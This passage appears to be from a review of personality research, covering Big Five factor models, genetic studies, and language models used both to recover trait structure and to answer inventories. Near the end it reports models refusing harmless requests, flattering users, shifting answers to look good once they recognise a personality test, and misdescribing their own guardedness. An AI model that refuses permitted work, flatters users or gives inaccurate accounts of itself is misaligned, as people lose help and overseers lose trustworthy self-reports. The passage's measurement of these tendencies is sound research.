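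Measuring one person repeatedly offers another test. If parties make Anna more comfortable with people, her ease should rise after a party, whereas a passing mood should raise her party-going and her ease together. The interval between measurements matters, because daily records might miss an influence that builds over ten years, and when a mood affects one answer sooner than another, the first can seem to influence the second. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, argue for models of the mechanisms of development that also explain how people come to differ. Testing such models would require records that follow people as they grow up.

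### What single items predict

If sociable answers correlate with an outcome only because of a shared factor, each answer's correlation with the outcome should be proportional to its loading on that factor. For example, if extraversion correlates with income at .30, the three statements should correlate with income at .24, .21 and .18. If only "Start conversations" correlates with income, something specific to that habit is probably responsible.

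René Mõttus and his colleagues call these specific characteristics nuances. In *Personality Traits Below Facets* (2017), they removed what each item shared with the Big Five and their facets, and examined the remainder. Two people who rated the same person agreed about this remainder to some extent, and it was partly stable over the years and partly heritable. Factor analysts normally treat it as unique to the item, and much of it as error, but random error would not show agreement, stability or heritability.

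Nuances also help with prediction. Seeboth and Mõttus (2018), in *Successful Explanations Start with Accurate Descriptions*, used data on 8,719 members of a British cohort to predict 40 outcomes. They compared predictions from the Big Five scores with predictions from the 50 individual items used to calculate them. They tested both on people whose data had not been used to build the predictions, so that fitting chance patterns would not give the items an advantage. On average, the items explained about 30 per cent more of the variance. This gain is relative, so if the Big Five scores explained 5 per cent of the variance in an outcome, a 30 per cent gain would mean that the items explained 6.5 per cent.

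An employer who cares only about prediction has a reason to use the individual items. For a realist, the result means that some of what psychologists attribute to broad traits comes from particular habits and attitudes. The result is still compatible with a common cause, because the factor model has always included a unique part for each item. But Seeboth and Mõttus also found that some of the Big Five scores' predictive power came from those unique parts, so a correlation between conscientiousness scores and an outcome is weak evidence that a broad trait of conscientiousness caused the outcome.

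### Do genes act through the factors?

If extraversion is a biological cause of sociable answers, genes that affect several of the answers should do so through extraversion. Twin studies can test this by correlating one twin's answer to one statement with the other twin's answer to a second statement. If the correlation is .28 for identical twins and .14 for fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives .28, the part of the two statements' correlation that comes from shared genetic influences. Environmental influences account for the rest.

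Suppose that half the variation in extraversion is genetic. If all shared influences pass through it, then half of every correlation between sociable answers must be genetic as well. If genes and surroundings can affect the answers by separate routes, the proportion can differ from pair to pair, as in this made-up example:

| Pair of statements | Correlation | Genetic part, if everything passes through one factor | Genetic part, if there are separate routes |
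|---|---|---|---|
| Start conversations; feel comfortable | .56 | .28 | .40 |
| Start conversations; talk to many people | .48 | .24 | .12 |
| Feel comfortable; talk to many people | .42 | .21 | .21 |

One factor fits the ordinary correlations perfectly in both cases, so a questionnaire given to unrelated people could never reveal the difference.

Sanja Franić and colleagues, including Borsboom, ran this test in *The Big Five Personality Traits* (2013). They analysed answers to a short version of McCrae and Costa's inventory from 7,900 adult Dutch twins, including 2,805 complete pairs. The genetic and environmental parts of the correlations each had a five-factor structure, but the two parts were not in the constant proportion that the common-cause model requires. The effects of genes and environment on the answers therefore did not all pass through the five traits.

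This is the most direct evidence against the simple common-cause account. A defender could reasonably reply that Five-Factor Theory includes facets, which could have genes of their own, and that Schimmack had shown how much a model's fit suffers when each item may reflect only one trait. The test does not rule out a weaker claim, that extraversion is one of several causes of sociable answers. The five-factor structure in both parts gives this claim some support, but genes and experiences acting on a network of habits might also produce that structure.

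Passing the test would not have proved a common cause either. In the mutualism example, if half the variation in each ability's own resources is genetic, then genetic and environmental differences combine in the same way in every ability, and half of every correlation is genetic, just as if there were one factor.

### Single variants and very large samples

Individual genetic variants can distinguish these two cases. Every variant that acted through a common cause would affect the items in proportion to their loadings on it. In the mutualism example, by contrast, a variant that improved the first ability's resources would affect the three abilities in the ratio 4:1:1, and one that improved the second's would affect them in the ratio 1:4:1. Genetic variants therefore serve the same purpose as the different courses for Ben, without anyone having to design them.

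Researchers look for such variants with genome-wide association studies, which test millions of places in the genome, one at a time, for a relation with a trait. With so many tests, researchers accept only very strong statistical evidence, and they need enormous samples because the effects are so small. Most of these studies analyse total scores, but in *Item-Level Analyses Reveal Genetic Heterogeneity in Neuroticism* (2018), Nagel and colleagues analysed twelve neuroticism items separately, with data from hundreds of thousands of people. Correlations between the genetic influences on any two items ranged from .38 to .91 and averaged .63. They identified 255 regions of the genome, 138 of which were related to only one item.

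An average genetic correlation of .63 means that the items share many of their genetic influences, more than one would expect if each had separate causes. But the correlations would all be 1 if every influence passed through one trait. The count of 138 is weaker evidence, because a variant with a small effect on every item may reach the strict threshold for only one of them by chance. The items also fell into two genetically similar groups, one about depressed mood and one about worry, so some of the shared influences may act through traits narrower than neuroticism.

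Studies of all five traits have since become much larger. *A Genome-Wide Investigation into the Underlying Genetic Architecture of Personality Traits and Overlap with Psychopathology* (Gupta et al., 2024) combined data from a large project on American veterans with earlier results, covering 237,390 to 682,688 people depending on the trait. It found 208 regions of the genome associated with neuroticism, 14 with extraversion, 7 with openness, 3 with agreeableness and 2 with conscientiousness. The large number for neuroticism partly reflects its larger sample.

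In a 2025 preprint, *Robust Inference and Widespread Genetic Correlates from a Large-Scale Genetic Association Study of Human Personality*, Ted Schwaba and colleagues combined data from 46 groups of participants, with between 611,000 and 1.14 million people for each trait. They reported 1,257 variants linked to the traits, 823 of them new. Common variants together accounted for 4.8 to 9.3 per cent of the variance in each trait, far below the half that twin studies suggest. The gap arises partly because genetic association studies miss rare variants and questionnaires contain error.

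The preprint also makes it harder to attribute the genetic findings to how people answer questionnaires. The effects were much the same when someone close to the participants rated their personalities, and when researchers used different inventories. Schwaba and colleagues also compared members of the same family, in data from 51,000 people, and the associations between genetic variants and personality hardly weakened. Siblings grow up in the same home but inherit different variants by chance, so a relation that holds between them is unlikely to come from the family's circumstances.

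Genes therefore influence what these scores measure. The many variants involved could still affect a single trait, just as thousands of variants affect height. But because these studies use total scores, they can't show whether a variant affects extraversion itself or only one of the habits that count towards the score.

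## Personality structure recovered from text, 2022 to 2026

While geneticists looked for causes of people's scores, other researchers factor-analysed relations between trait words that came from a language model rather than from people. This reopened D'Andrade's question of whether the factors lie in language. His judges compared the meanings of words, but unlike a language model, which has only text, they had also spent their lives watching other people.

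### A correlation matrix without people

A rating study produces a table with a column for each adjective and a row for each person rated. Researchers correlate "talkative" with "sociable" by comparing the two columns. A language model also represents each adjective as a column of numbers, called a vector, so the same calculation works. The rows are now coordinates of the model's vector space rather than people. Many researchers use cosine similarity instead of the correlation. They multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = .96. Researchers then run the factor analysis as usual.

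Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, used a language model to look for personality structure in 435 familiar adjectives, for which Saucier and Goldberg had collected 899 self- and peer-ratings in the 1990s. They put each adjective, preceded by two blanks, into a sentence about what "those close to me" say of my personality. They passed the sentence through DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that can fill in blanks, and averaged its vectors at the two blanks. Those vectors depend on which words would fit the blanks, so "talkative" and "sociable" will have similar vectors if they make the same words likely.

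Cutler and Condon compared the components from the model's vectors with those from the human ratings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine similarity of two lists of loadings. By the convention they cite, two components are identical if the coefficient is above .95 and fairly similar if it is from .85 to .94. The first three components reached .89, .79 and .79 before rotation. After varimax rotation, Agreeableness, Extraversion and Conscientiousness matched at .79 to .85, mostly a little below the threshold for fair similarity, and Neuroticism and Intellect did not appear as separate components.

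Cutler and Condon tried numerous models and sentences before choosing these, so they also reported how much the choice affected their results. The first three components appeared with seven of eight sentences, and with word lists ranging from 83 adjectives to nearly all of Allport and Odbert's. The choice of model mattered more than the sentence or word list. The larger general-purpose models did best, one trained to flag toxic comments gave a single component, and none of the 18 models gave separate components for Neuroticism and Intellect.

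They also claim that the model's correlations agreed in sign with about 96 per cent of the statistically significant human ones. This overstates the match, because the exceptions were 4.5 per cent of all pairs of adjectives, including pairs whose correlations were not significant. With 899 ratings, a correlation must exceed about .086 to be significant at the level they used. Half of the human correlations were weaker than .07, so at most half were significant, and the exceptions make up at least 9 per cent of those.

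### Five components from 208 stories

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, used word probabilities instead of vectors. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 208 personal stories and computed the model's probability of describing each story's writer with each of Goldberg's 100 marker adjectives. Some adjectives are rare whatever the story. "Introverted" had an average probability of about 1 in 300, but "unenvious" had one of about 1 in 485 million. Suh and colleagues therefore took logarithms and subtracted each adjective's average, which left how much each story raised or lowered that adjective's probability. They then applied singular value decomposition, the calculation behind principal components, to the resulting table of stories by adjectives.

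Five components captured 74.3 per cent of the variance, and Suh and colleagues matched each of them to one of the Big Five. In the human ratings that Cutler and Condon reanalysed, five components captured only 22.4 per cent. Much of this difference probably comes from the stories, which GPT-4 wrote from prompts that set each of the Big Five traits high or low, in all 32 combinations. Stories written to vary on five traits would be expected to produce five large components. The study is good evidence that Llama's word probabilities respond to traits that another model wrote into a story, but poor evidence that ordinary text would yield the same five components.

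The match was also looser than the summary suggests. "Careless" had the largest loading on the "extraversion" component. The ten highest loadings on the "openness" component were for words such as "anxious" and "withdrawn", with "creative" and a few related words at the other end. Even so, a story's position on that component was enough to classify its author correctly as open or closed to experience about 80 per cent of the time.

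### Clusters instead of components

Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, came to the opposite conclusion. They used a model that its developer had adapted to personality text to turn 2,818 trait adjectives, each on its own, into embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole words or sentences. They then sorted the adjectives into six groups, a number they chose, using k-means, which assigns each word to the nearest group average, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups settle. The groups did not resemble the Big Five. The tightest contained words for inadequacy, such as "unlovable", "incompetent" and "unlikable". Bouguettaya and Stuart concluded that, without a social context, a negative dimension organises the meanings of trait words. One tight group is weak evidence for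 this, since those words also share negative prefixes.

They next tested how well the groups described a million Reddit comments. One group accounted for over 83 per cent of the trait adjectives in most discussion communities, so it hardly distinguished them. Replacing the six groups with the Big Five, represented by averages of 50 marker adjectives, separated the communities better. A forum on attention deficit disorder had the highest share of words related to Conscientiousness (15.5 per cent), and one on marriage had the highest share related to Neuroticism (19.1 per cent).

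"Better" is partly a matter of judgement here, because Bouguettaya and Stuart looked for the most nuanced and interpretable differences. The shares measure what people wrote about, not whether they were conscientious or neurotic. In a numerical test with 300 inventory statements, the average similarity of a statement to its nearest group was slightly higher for the Big Five (.312) than for the six clusters (.308). Bouguettaya and Stuart acknowledge that the embedding model may have been biased towards the Big Five because of how its developer built it.

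Much of the conflict with Cutler and Condon probably comes from the choice of clusters over components. Suppose that four words lie at these points:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| Talkative | (1, 0) |
| Silent | (−1, 0) |
| Anxious | (0, 1) |
| Calm | (0, −1) |

Where a component analysis finds two dimensions, each with opposites at its ends, k-means needs four groups, because opposites are far apart and cannot share one. Five such dimensions could need ten groups, so sorting words into six would be a poor way to look for them. Bouguettaya and Stuart report that other clustering methods made little difference, but any method that groups words by closeness has this problem.

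The sentence around each word may also matter. "Cold" on its own could refer to the weather, but in Cutler and Condon's sentence its closest neighbours included "aloof" and "detached". The length of the word list is a less likely explanation, because Cutler and Condon still found their first three components when they used nearly 18,000 words.

The studies' findings are also more alike than their conclusions. Cutler and Condon's first component was about as large as the next two combined, and its top words were all compliments, including "sincere", "generous" and "intelligent". Praise and blame are therefore prominent in both analyses, as they were in Peabody's.

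### Predicting answers from wording

Inventory statements allow a closer test, because researchers can compare the similarity of two statements with the correlation between people's answers to them. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) review a decade of such comparisons in *semanticfa*. In 2014, Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues used the texts in which words occur to measure the similarity of statements in workplace surveys. This similarity explained 47 to 79 per cent of the variance in the correlations between answers. For a five-factor personality inventory, the same methods predicted almost nothing. Arnulf's group later suggested that answers to such inventories contain information that the wording does not, because the statements ask about a wide range of past behaviour.

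Newer models do better, but they have trouble with opposites. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) found that a standard embedding model placed "I am the life of the party" about as close to "I keep in the background" (.35) as to "I make friends easily" (.32). Sentences on the same topic tend to get similar embeddings even when they contradict each other. Hommel and Arslan therefore trained the model first on about 570,000 sentence pairs, with a negative target for contradictory pairs, and then on 74,339 correlations between people's answers to inventory items.

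The researchers registered the model's predictions in advance for 246 items that were not in its training data, then collected answers from a new sample and kept 387 people for the main analysis. Across 30,135 pairs of items, the predicted and observed correlations correlated at .59 after correction for sampling error. For whole scales, they correlated at .84, because the errors for single items partly cancel out. Predictions were much more accurate for items about work than for items about social attitudes.

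The model works "from text alone", as their paper's title puts it, only in the sense that it needs no human answers to the new items. It had already learned from human answers to other items which kinds of statement go together. Before either round of training, it reached only .33 for pairs of items, or 11 per cent of the variance, compared with 35 per cent afterwards. The lower figure is a better estimate of how much similarity of wording can predict by itself, though it is probably too low because the untrained model rarely predicts a negative correlation.

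Hommel and Arslan report that an early version of Wulff and Mata's work reached only .22 for items, using a model not adapted to the task. In the version published in 2025, Wulff and Mata adapted the model and came close to Hommel and Arslan's accuracy, but they predicted only the size of each correlation, not its sign. The sign matters less for their purpose, which was to use the embeddings to find scales that measure the same thing under different names.

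In their own example, Yanitski and Westbury used the IPIP's 50 statements and an embedding model that they did not train on answers. The statements' similarities in meaning correlated at .46 with the correlations among the answers of 874,434 people. A factor analysis of the similarities gave five factors, but two of them mixed extraversion statements with agreeableness ones. Openness matched its human factor best (.92) and Agreeableness worst (.52). Cutler and Condon's earlier study of adjectives had recovered Agreeableness well but not Openness. The factors found in language therefore seem to depend on the items and the model, much as the human factors depended on the choice of words.

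### Two readings of the same result

This is roughly what D'Andrade's view predicts. If ratings correlate because the descriptions overlap in meaning, anything that measures the overlap should reproduce some of the factors. Cutler and Condon partly agree, concluding that most of what raters have in common is semantic. But they take this as support for the lexical hypothesis, the view that language records how people differ. They suggest that departures from the common pattern probably reflect what the rated individuals were like.

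Recovery from text cannot settle this, because training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. "Talkative" and "sociable" may share contexts because their meanings overlap or because writers often describe people who are both, and the vectors end up close together in either case.

Cases in which wording and answers give different results are more informative, because they show that overlap in meaning is not the only source of correlated answers. Yanitski and Westbury describe a 2026 study by Kojima and colleagues of 145 psychiatric symptoms in Japanese. Insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the embeddings, presumably because the same people suffer from both, although the descriptions have little in common. In a 2025 study by Feraco and Toffalini, about half of the factor models that failed to fit the similarities among character-strength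 items did fit the answers of 31,697 people.

Some evidence also suggests that models carry more information about people than the similarity in meaning between statements does. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had the models fill in nine other questionnaires as each person. In the 2025 version of the paper, the correlations between scales in the generated answers accounted for more than 89 per cent of the variance in the human correlations, much more than predictions from semantic similarity did. That fits the view that text records how people differ. However, the training text may also have included psychology papers that report such correlations, so the models may have learned them from those papers rather than from descriptions of people.

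Even descriptions of people convey the writer's impressions rather than record behaviour. A novelist who believes that talkative people are sociable will write characters who are both, and a model trained on the novel will reproduce that association whether or not it is true of real people. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) matched 385 trait scales in a model's activations to human ratings of fictional characters. They accordingly describe the human ratings as shared impressions, not true dispositions.

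To separate the two readings, researchers need a measure of behaviour that does not rely on trait words, such as minutes of talk in recorded conversations and the number of evenings spent with other people. Judges could then rate how far one behaviour in each pair implies the other by definition. Suppose that these ratings correlate at .80 with the model's similarities and at .50 with the correlations in the records. Overlap in meaning alone would then make the model's similarities correlate with those in the records at .80 × .50 = .40. If the actual figure were .40, the partial correlation controlling for the ratings would be zero, and the model would add nothing to the definitions. If it were .60, the partial correlation would be .38, and text would contain information beyond the definitions about which behaviours go together.

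Researchers could test where such information comes from by training two small models on the same stories, but with one set rewritten so that talkative characters avoid company. All definitions would stay the same. If "talkative" ended up further from "sociable" in the model trained on the rewritten stories, the vectors would depend on how writers portray people as well as on what the words mean. Researchers would still need the behavioural records to check whether the writers had portrayed people accurately.

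## Personality inventories given to language models, 2022 to 2026

A language model can answer a personality inventory itself, as well as predict how people would answer it. By 2022, several groups of researchers had given inventories to models and reported the total scores as the models' own personalities. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes an early project in which Guangyuan Jiang and colleagues found that larger models trained to follow instructions answered much as an agreeable and conscientious person would. The meaning of such scores depends on how the researchers obtained the answers and what they compared.

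### From a statement to a score

People fill in an inventory in one sitting, but researchers more often give a model each statement in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The prompt contains an instruction, the statement and the answer scale. Contreras, for example, told each model that there were no right or wrong answers and asked it to rate how well one statement described its typical behaviour, using a single number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

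The researcher can then let the model write a number, or look up the probabilities it gives to the tokens "1" to "5". If these are .05, .10, .15, .50 and .20, the most probable answer is 4, but the probability-weighted average is 3.7. Asking the same question many times and averaging the written numbers also gives about 3.7, if the system draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At a "temperature" setting of zero, it always picks the most probable token and so writes 4 every time. Contreras asked every question 30 times with random draws. For the seven models whose probabilities were available, the average of the written numbers and the probability-weighted average correlated at .999.

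Researchers then score the answers as they would a person's, reversing those to statements such as "Keep in the background".

### What varies from one set of answers to the next

Coefficient alpha and factor analysis both rely on differences between respondents. People already differ from one another, but researchers who study a single model must create the differences, usually by assigning it roles. For example, they might tell a model to answer ten statements as a party host in half of the prompts and as a hermit in the other half. If the host always gives the sociable answer and the hermit always gives the unsociable one, all the answers correlate perfectly and alpha is 1. That result shows that the model can keep up a role across ten statements, but not how it would answer without one.

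If a model without an assigned role gives the moderately sociable answer to every statement on every run, its answers are perfectly consistent, but Cronbach's alpha can't be calculated because they don't vary. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. Without roles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most statements on every run, even at higher temperatures, so there was too little variation for a factor analysis.

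Researchers have treated GPT-4 both as one individual whose answers vary a little and as a population from which each prompt draws a member. Comparing many models without assigning them roles is closer to what psychologists do with people, because the researchers then don't create the differences between the models. But there are only dozens of models to compare, and those from one developer share much of their training.

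### The case that the scores are valid

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) made the most thorough case for using inventories on models. A revised version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers tested 18 models, the newest being GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 2024.

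The researchers gave each model 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing a statement and five versions of the answer scale. The biographies included details such as a fondness for Halloween or for remodelling homes, but did not name traits. With each prompt, the model rated 419 statements from a 300-item Big Five inventory (the IPIP-NEO), a 44-item one (the BFI) and eleven questionnaires on related matters such as aggression and creativity.

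Models that had only been pre-trained gave inconsistent scores. In three pre-trained versions of Llama 2, scores for the same trait on the two inventories hardly correlated. In the versions Meta had trained further for conversation, they correlated at about .6 to .8, and in GPT-4o and the largest instruction-trained version of Google's PaLM, the correlations reached .90. The reliability of a mid-sized instruction-trained PaLM was in the mid to high .90s, while alpha for its pre-trained counterpart ranged from −.55 to .67. The scores also related to the other questionnaires much as people's do. In the largest PaLM model, for example, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement.

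A tendency to agree with everything cannot explain these results, because nearly half the statements in the long inventory are reversed. But the traits were not cleanly separate. In the largest PaLM model, scores for the same trait on the two inventories had an average correlation of .90, which was .51 higher than the average for different traits. Scores for different traits must therefore have correlated at about .39 in absolute value, although the Big Five are supposed to be only weakly related.

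Serapio-García and colleagues then tried to set the models' traits through instructions. They specified nine levels of each trait using 104 adjectives, many of them Goldberg's, and qualifiers from "a bit" to "extremely". In eleven of the twelve models they tested this way, the instructed level and the inventory score correlated at .80 or more on average. The largest PaLM model's scores moved by 3.67 of a possible 4 points between the lowest and highest instructions. When the instructions covered all five traits at once, the best models' scores still moved by at least 2.5 points on average.

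Agreement between questionnaires is weak evidence about behaviour, so the researchers also had four of the models write social media posts from the same prompts. A program that estimates personality from text rated the posts. Its ratings correlated with the inventory scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people.

This shows that an instruction to be talkative affects more than the answers to a questionnaire. But the instruction influences both the answers and the posts. If the instructed level correlates at .90 with the inventory score and at .75 with the ratings of the posts, which is plausible given the reported results, then the scores and ratings should correlate at .90 × .75 = .68 without any other link. That is about what the researchers observed. The comparison with people is also uneven, because nobody had told the people to be extremely extraverted before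 they wrote their posts.

The results therefore support the claim that models can role-play a described trait, producing answers and posts that fit the description, and that larger models do this better. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that such prompts can also change how well a model performs on tasks. These findings do not establish that a model without such a prompt has a level of extraversion that its answers reveal.

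### Agreement, good impressions and the form of the question

The first critical studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so their figures are out of date, but some of the problems they identified persist.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the IPIP's 50 statements without assigning them roles and looked for what they called agree bias. If a model averages 4 on statements such as "Start conversations" and also 4 on reversed ones such as "Keep in the background", the second average becomes 2 after reversal, and the difference of 2 is its agree bias. A respondent who answers 5 to everything has a bias of 4. The average among about a million people was close to zero, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, though 11 per cent of people had a larger bias than GPT-4. The same four researchers also reported these findings in a 2023 workshop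 paper with Florian Dorner as first author.

Models can also give answers that make a good impression. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five inventory in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. The more statements a model received in one conversation, the further its answers shifted towards the desirable end of each trait, apparently because the statements together revealed that this was a personality test. GPT-4's answers shifted by as much as 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by .98. A shift of 1.20 would take an average person to about the 88th percentile. The effect was larger in the newer models.

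The form of the question affects models' answers too. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) reports that some models changed their answers when the researchers reordered the options, while others chose the same option for most statements regardless of the order. Akshat Gupta, Xiaoyang Song and Gopala Anumanchipalli varied both the wording of the questions and the order of the options in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023). They argued that a test whose results depend on either does not measure personality, because people's results don't depend on the order of the options.

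Later work found similar effects outside personality tests. In a 2025 study of moral dilemmas, Oh and Demberg replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the GPT models' earlier preferences reversed (described in Lin, *From Prompts to Constructs*, *Annual Review of Psychology*, 2027).

### Human factor models and models' answers

To compare people's and models' scores, researchers need an inventory that works the same way for both, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. Respondents with the same level of a trait must be equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. For example, if a model and a person are equally extraverted, they should be equally likely to agree with "Start conversations".

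Sühr and colleagues tested one precondition of this by assigning 100 short roles to each of their three models and having the model complete the 60-item BFI-2, a later version of the BFI, in each role. If the inventory worked as it does for people, the answers would vary along five components, with the statements for each trait loading highly on a separate component. None of the models produced this pattern. GPT-4 partly separated the reversed statements from the rest, but the other two models did not.

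The researchers also used confirmatory factor analysis to test a model with all five factors. The comparative fit index, which should be at least .95, was at best .58 for GPT-4 and .32 for Llama 2. Yet Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was as high as .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2, above the .87 for people.

The low CFI is weak evidence alone, because the corresponding figure for people was only .71, and McCrae and Costa had met the same difficulty in 1996. The effect of refining the factor model is stronger evidence. Replacing the single factor for each trait with three narrower ones raised the average CFI for people from .79 to .90 but lowered GPT-4's from .78 to .55. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brought the human data close to an acceptable fit, but the calculation for the language models did not reach a solution. The kind of refinement Schimmack had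 used to defend the Big Five therefore did not make the factor model fit the language models' answers. One hundred questionnaires are few for a factor analysis of 60 statements, so the contrast between people and language models deserves more weight than the exact figures.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) treated models' supposed traits as latent variables. Contreras lists it among the studies that failed to reproduce the human factor structure in models' answers. According to the position paper *Position* (2025), if measurement invariance fails, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if they have a personality at all.

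### How a response bias imitates a trait

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) ran a much larger comparison that separated traits from habits of answering. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, they gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 models without assigning them roles. Ten were proprietary, including GPT-5.4 and Claude models, and 46 had openly available weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They treated each model as one respondent and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

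Suppose that two respondents both average 4 on the ordinary statements for extraversion. The first averages 2 on the reversed statements, and the second averages 4. Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait and the bias as

trait = 3 + (ordinary average − reversed average) / 2

bias = (ordinary average + reversed average) / 2 − 3

The first respondent has a trait level of 4 and no bias. The second has a trait level of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1. An inventory with only ordinary statements would give both the same score.

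The correlation between the two averages also shows whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in bias. It will be negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with high ordinary averages will have low reversed ones, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Across the five traits, it ranged from −.69 to −.82 for people and from .61 to .81 for models. Adding 1 to the correlation and halving the result gives the share of the differences that comes from bias. For neuroticism, this is (1 + .68) / 2 = .84 for models and (1 − .82) / 2 = .09 for people. Across all five traits, the share was 81 to 90 per cent for models and 9 to 16 per cent for people.

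A bias of this kind can produce an excellent alpha. Suppose that models differ only in how readily they agree, and that any two of their answers correlate at .60 as a result. For ten statements that all point the same way,

alpha = 10 × .60 / (1 + 9 × .60) = .94

If five of the ten statements are reversed, as in the IPIP's extraversion scale, the result is very different. After the scorer reverses those answers, 20 of the 45 pairs still correlate at .60, but the other 25 correlate at −.60. The average correlation is −.067, and alpha becomes −1.67, which is impossible for a share of variance. The models and their habit of agreeing are the same as before, and only the wording of the statements has changed.

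Meyer and colleagues found nearly this pattern in 29 scales and tasks, five from the inventory and 24 about attitudes to risk. When all or nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, the models' alphas ranged from .85 to .96. When half were reversed, the average correlation between items was about zero and some alphas were negative. The share of reversed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −.41 for people. Tasks in which the model chose between lotteries were no less vulnerable to this kind of bias than questionnaires, because a model that prefers the option labelled "B" will appear to favour risk if "B" is usually the riskier option.

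Reversed statements often contain a negation, which models sometimes mishandle, but leaving out the negated statements hardly changed the results. In the 2026 data, some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, which fits poorly with Sühr and colleagues' earlier suggestion that training on human preferences makes models tend to agree with statements. Meyer and colleagues do not know what causes the bias.

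The proprietary models were less biased than the rest. Their median bias was about the same as people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice people's on openness and extraversion. The 81 to 90 per cent figure comes from a panel of mostly small open models, and its ten proprietary models are too few to calculate a separate share with any confidence. The figure is therefore better evidence against ranking the 56 models by their inventory scores than for dismissing every score from a leading model.

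Balanced wording cannot distinguish agreeableness from training to make a good impression. A model trained that way will agree that it is considerate and disagree that it is rude. Its average will be high on ordinary items and low on reversed ones, as if it were agreeable, and the formulas will count the difference as trait. Even a high alpha on a perfectly balanced scale therefore shows only that something shifts the answers together according to the items' meaning. It could be a disposition to behave considerately, a learned way of describing oneself, or a sentence in the prompt. Researchers have to look at behaviour to tell which it is.

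### Answers compared with behaviour

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) questions whether a model's self-assessment is any guide to what it does in realistic situations, and introduces a test that uses described situations instead. In another 2024 study, cited by Contreras, Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the BFI but 5 out of 5 when it had to choose what to do in a described situation. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), by Han and colleagues, is about this dissociation between self-reports and behaviour.

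All these studies used human traits, so a mismatch could have two explanations. A model's answers might be uninformative, or traits such as extraversion might be the wrong ones to ask a chatbot about. Contreras tried to rule out the second explanation by writing 300 items about behaviour in which language models are known to differ, such as flattering the user, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and about half of the statements were reversed. The other 60 were situations with four possible responses. In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

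A factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five factors, which did not correspond to the Big Five. Contreras kept 100 statements to measure them, with alphas from .930 to .974. The factors from the first 15 runs matched those from the other 15, with congruence coefficients of at least .957.

Contreras next collected behaviour. Each model replied five times to 20 everyday requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, which gave 2,500 replies. On the online platform Prolific, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the same five characteristics, and three language models rated all of them. Across the 25 models, the correlations were:

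| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, gives structured replies | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | .10 | .55 |
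| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .51 |

The mismatch was most striking for guardedness. People and models largely agreed about which systems were cautious, so the differences were detectable, but the systems' self-ratings did not reflect them. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself nearly two standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was the only factor with a sizeable correlation between self-ratings and human ratings. The human ratings were so unreliable that even perfect self-knowledge could have produced a correlation of only about .55. However, self-rated verbosity was almost unrelated to the number of words in a model's replies (.12).

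The raters in McCrae and Costa's study agreed much better with people's own reports, but they knew the people they rated, while the raters on Prolific had only single replies to judge.

The small number of models limits what the study can establish. The 95 per cent interval for the average correlation runs from −.07 to .18, so a close correspondence across the five factors is unlikely. But the interval for responsiveness alone runs from −.21 to .46. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of .40 would require about 50 models.

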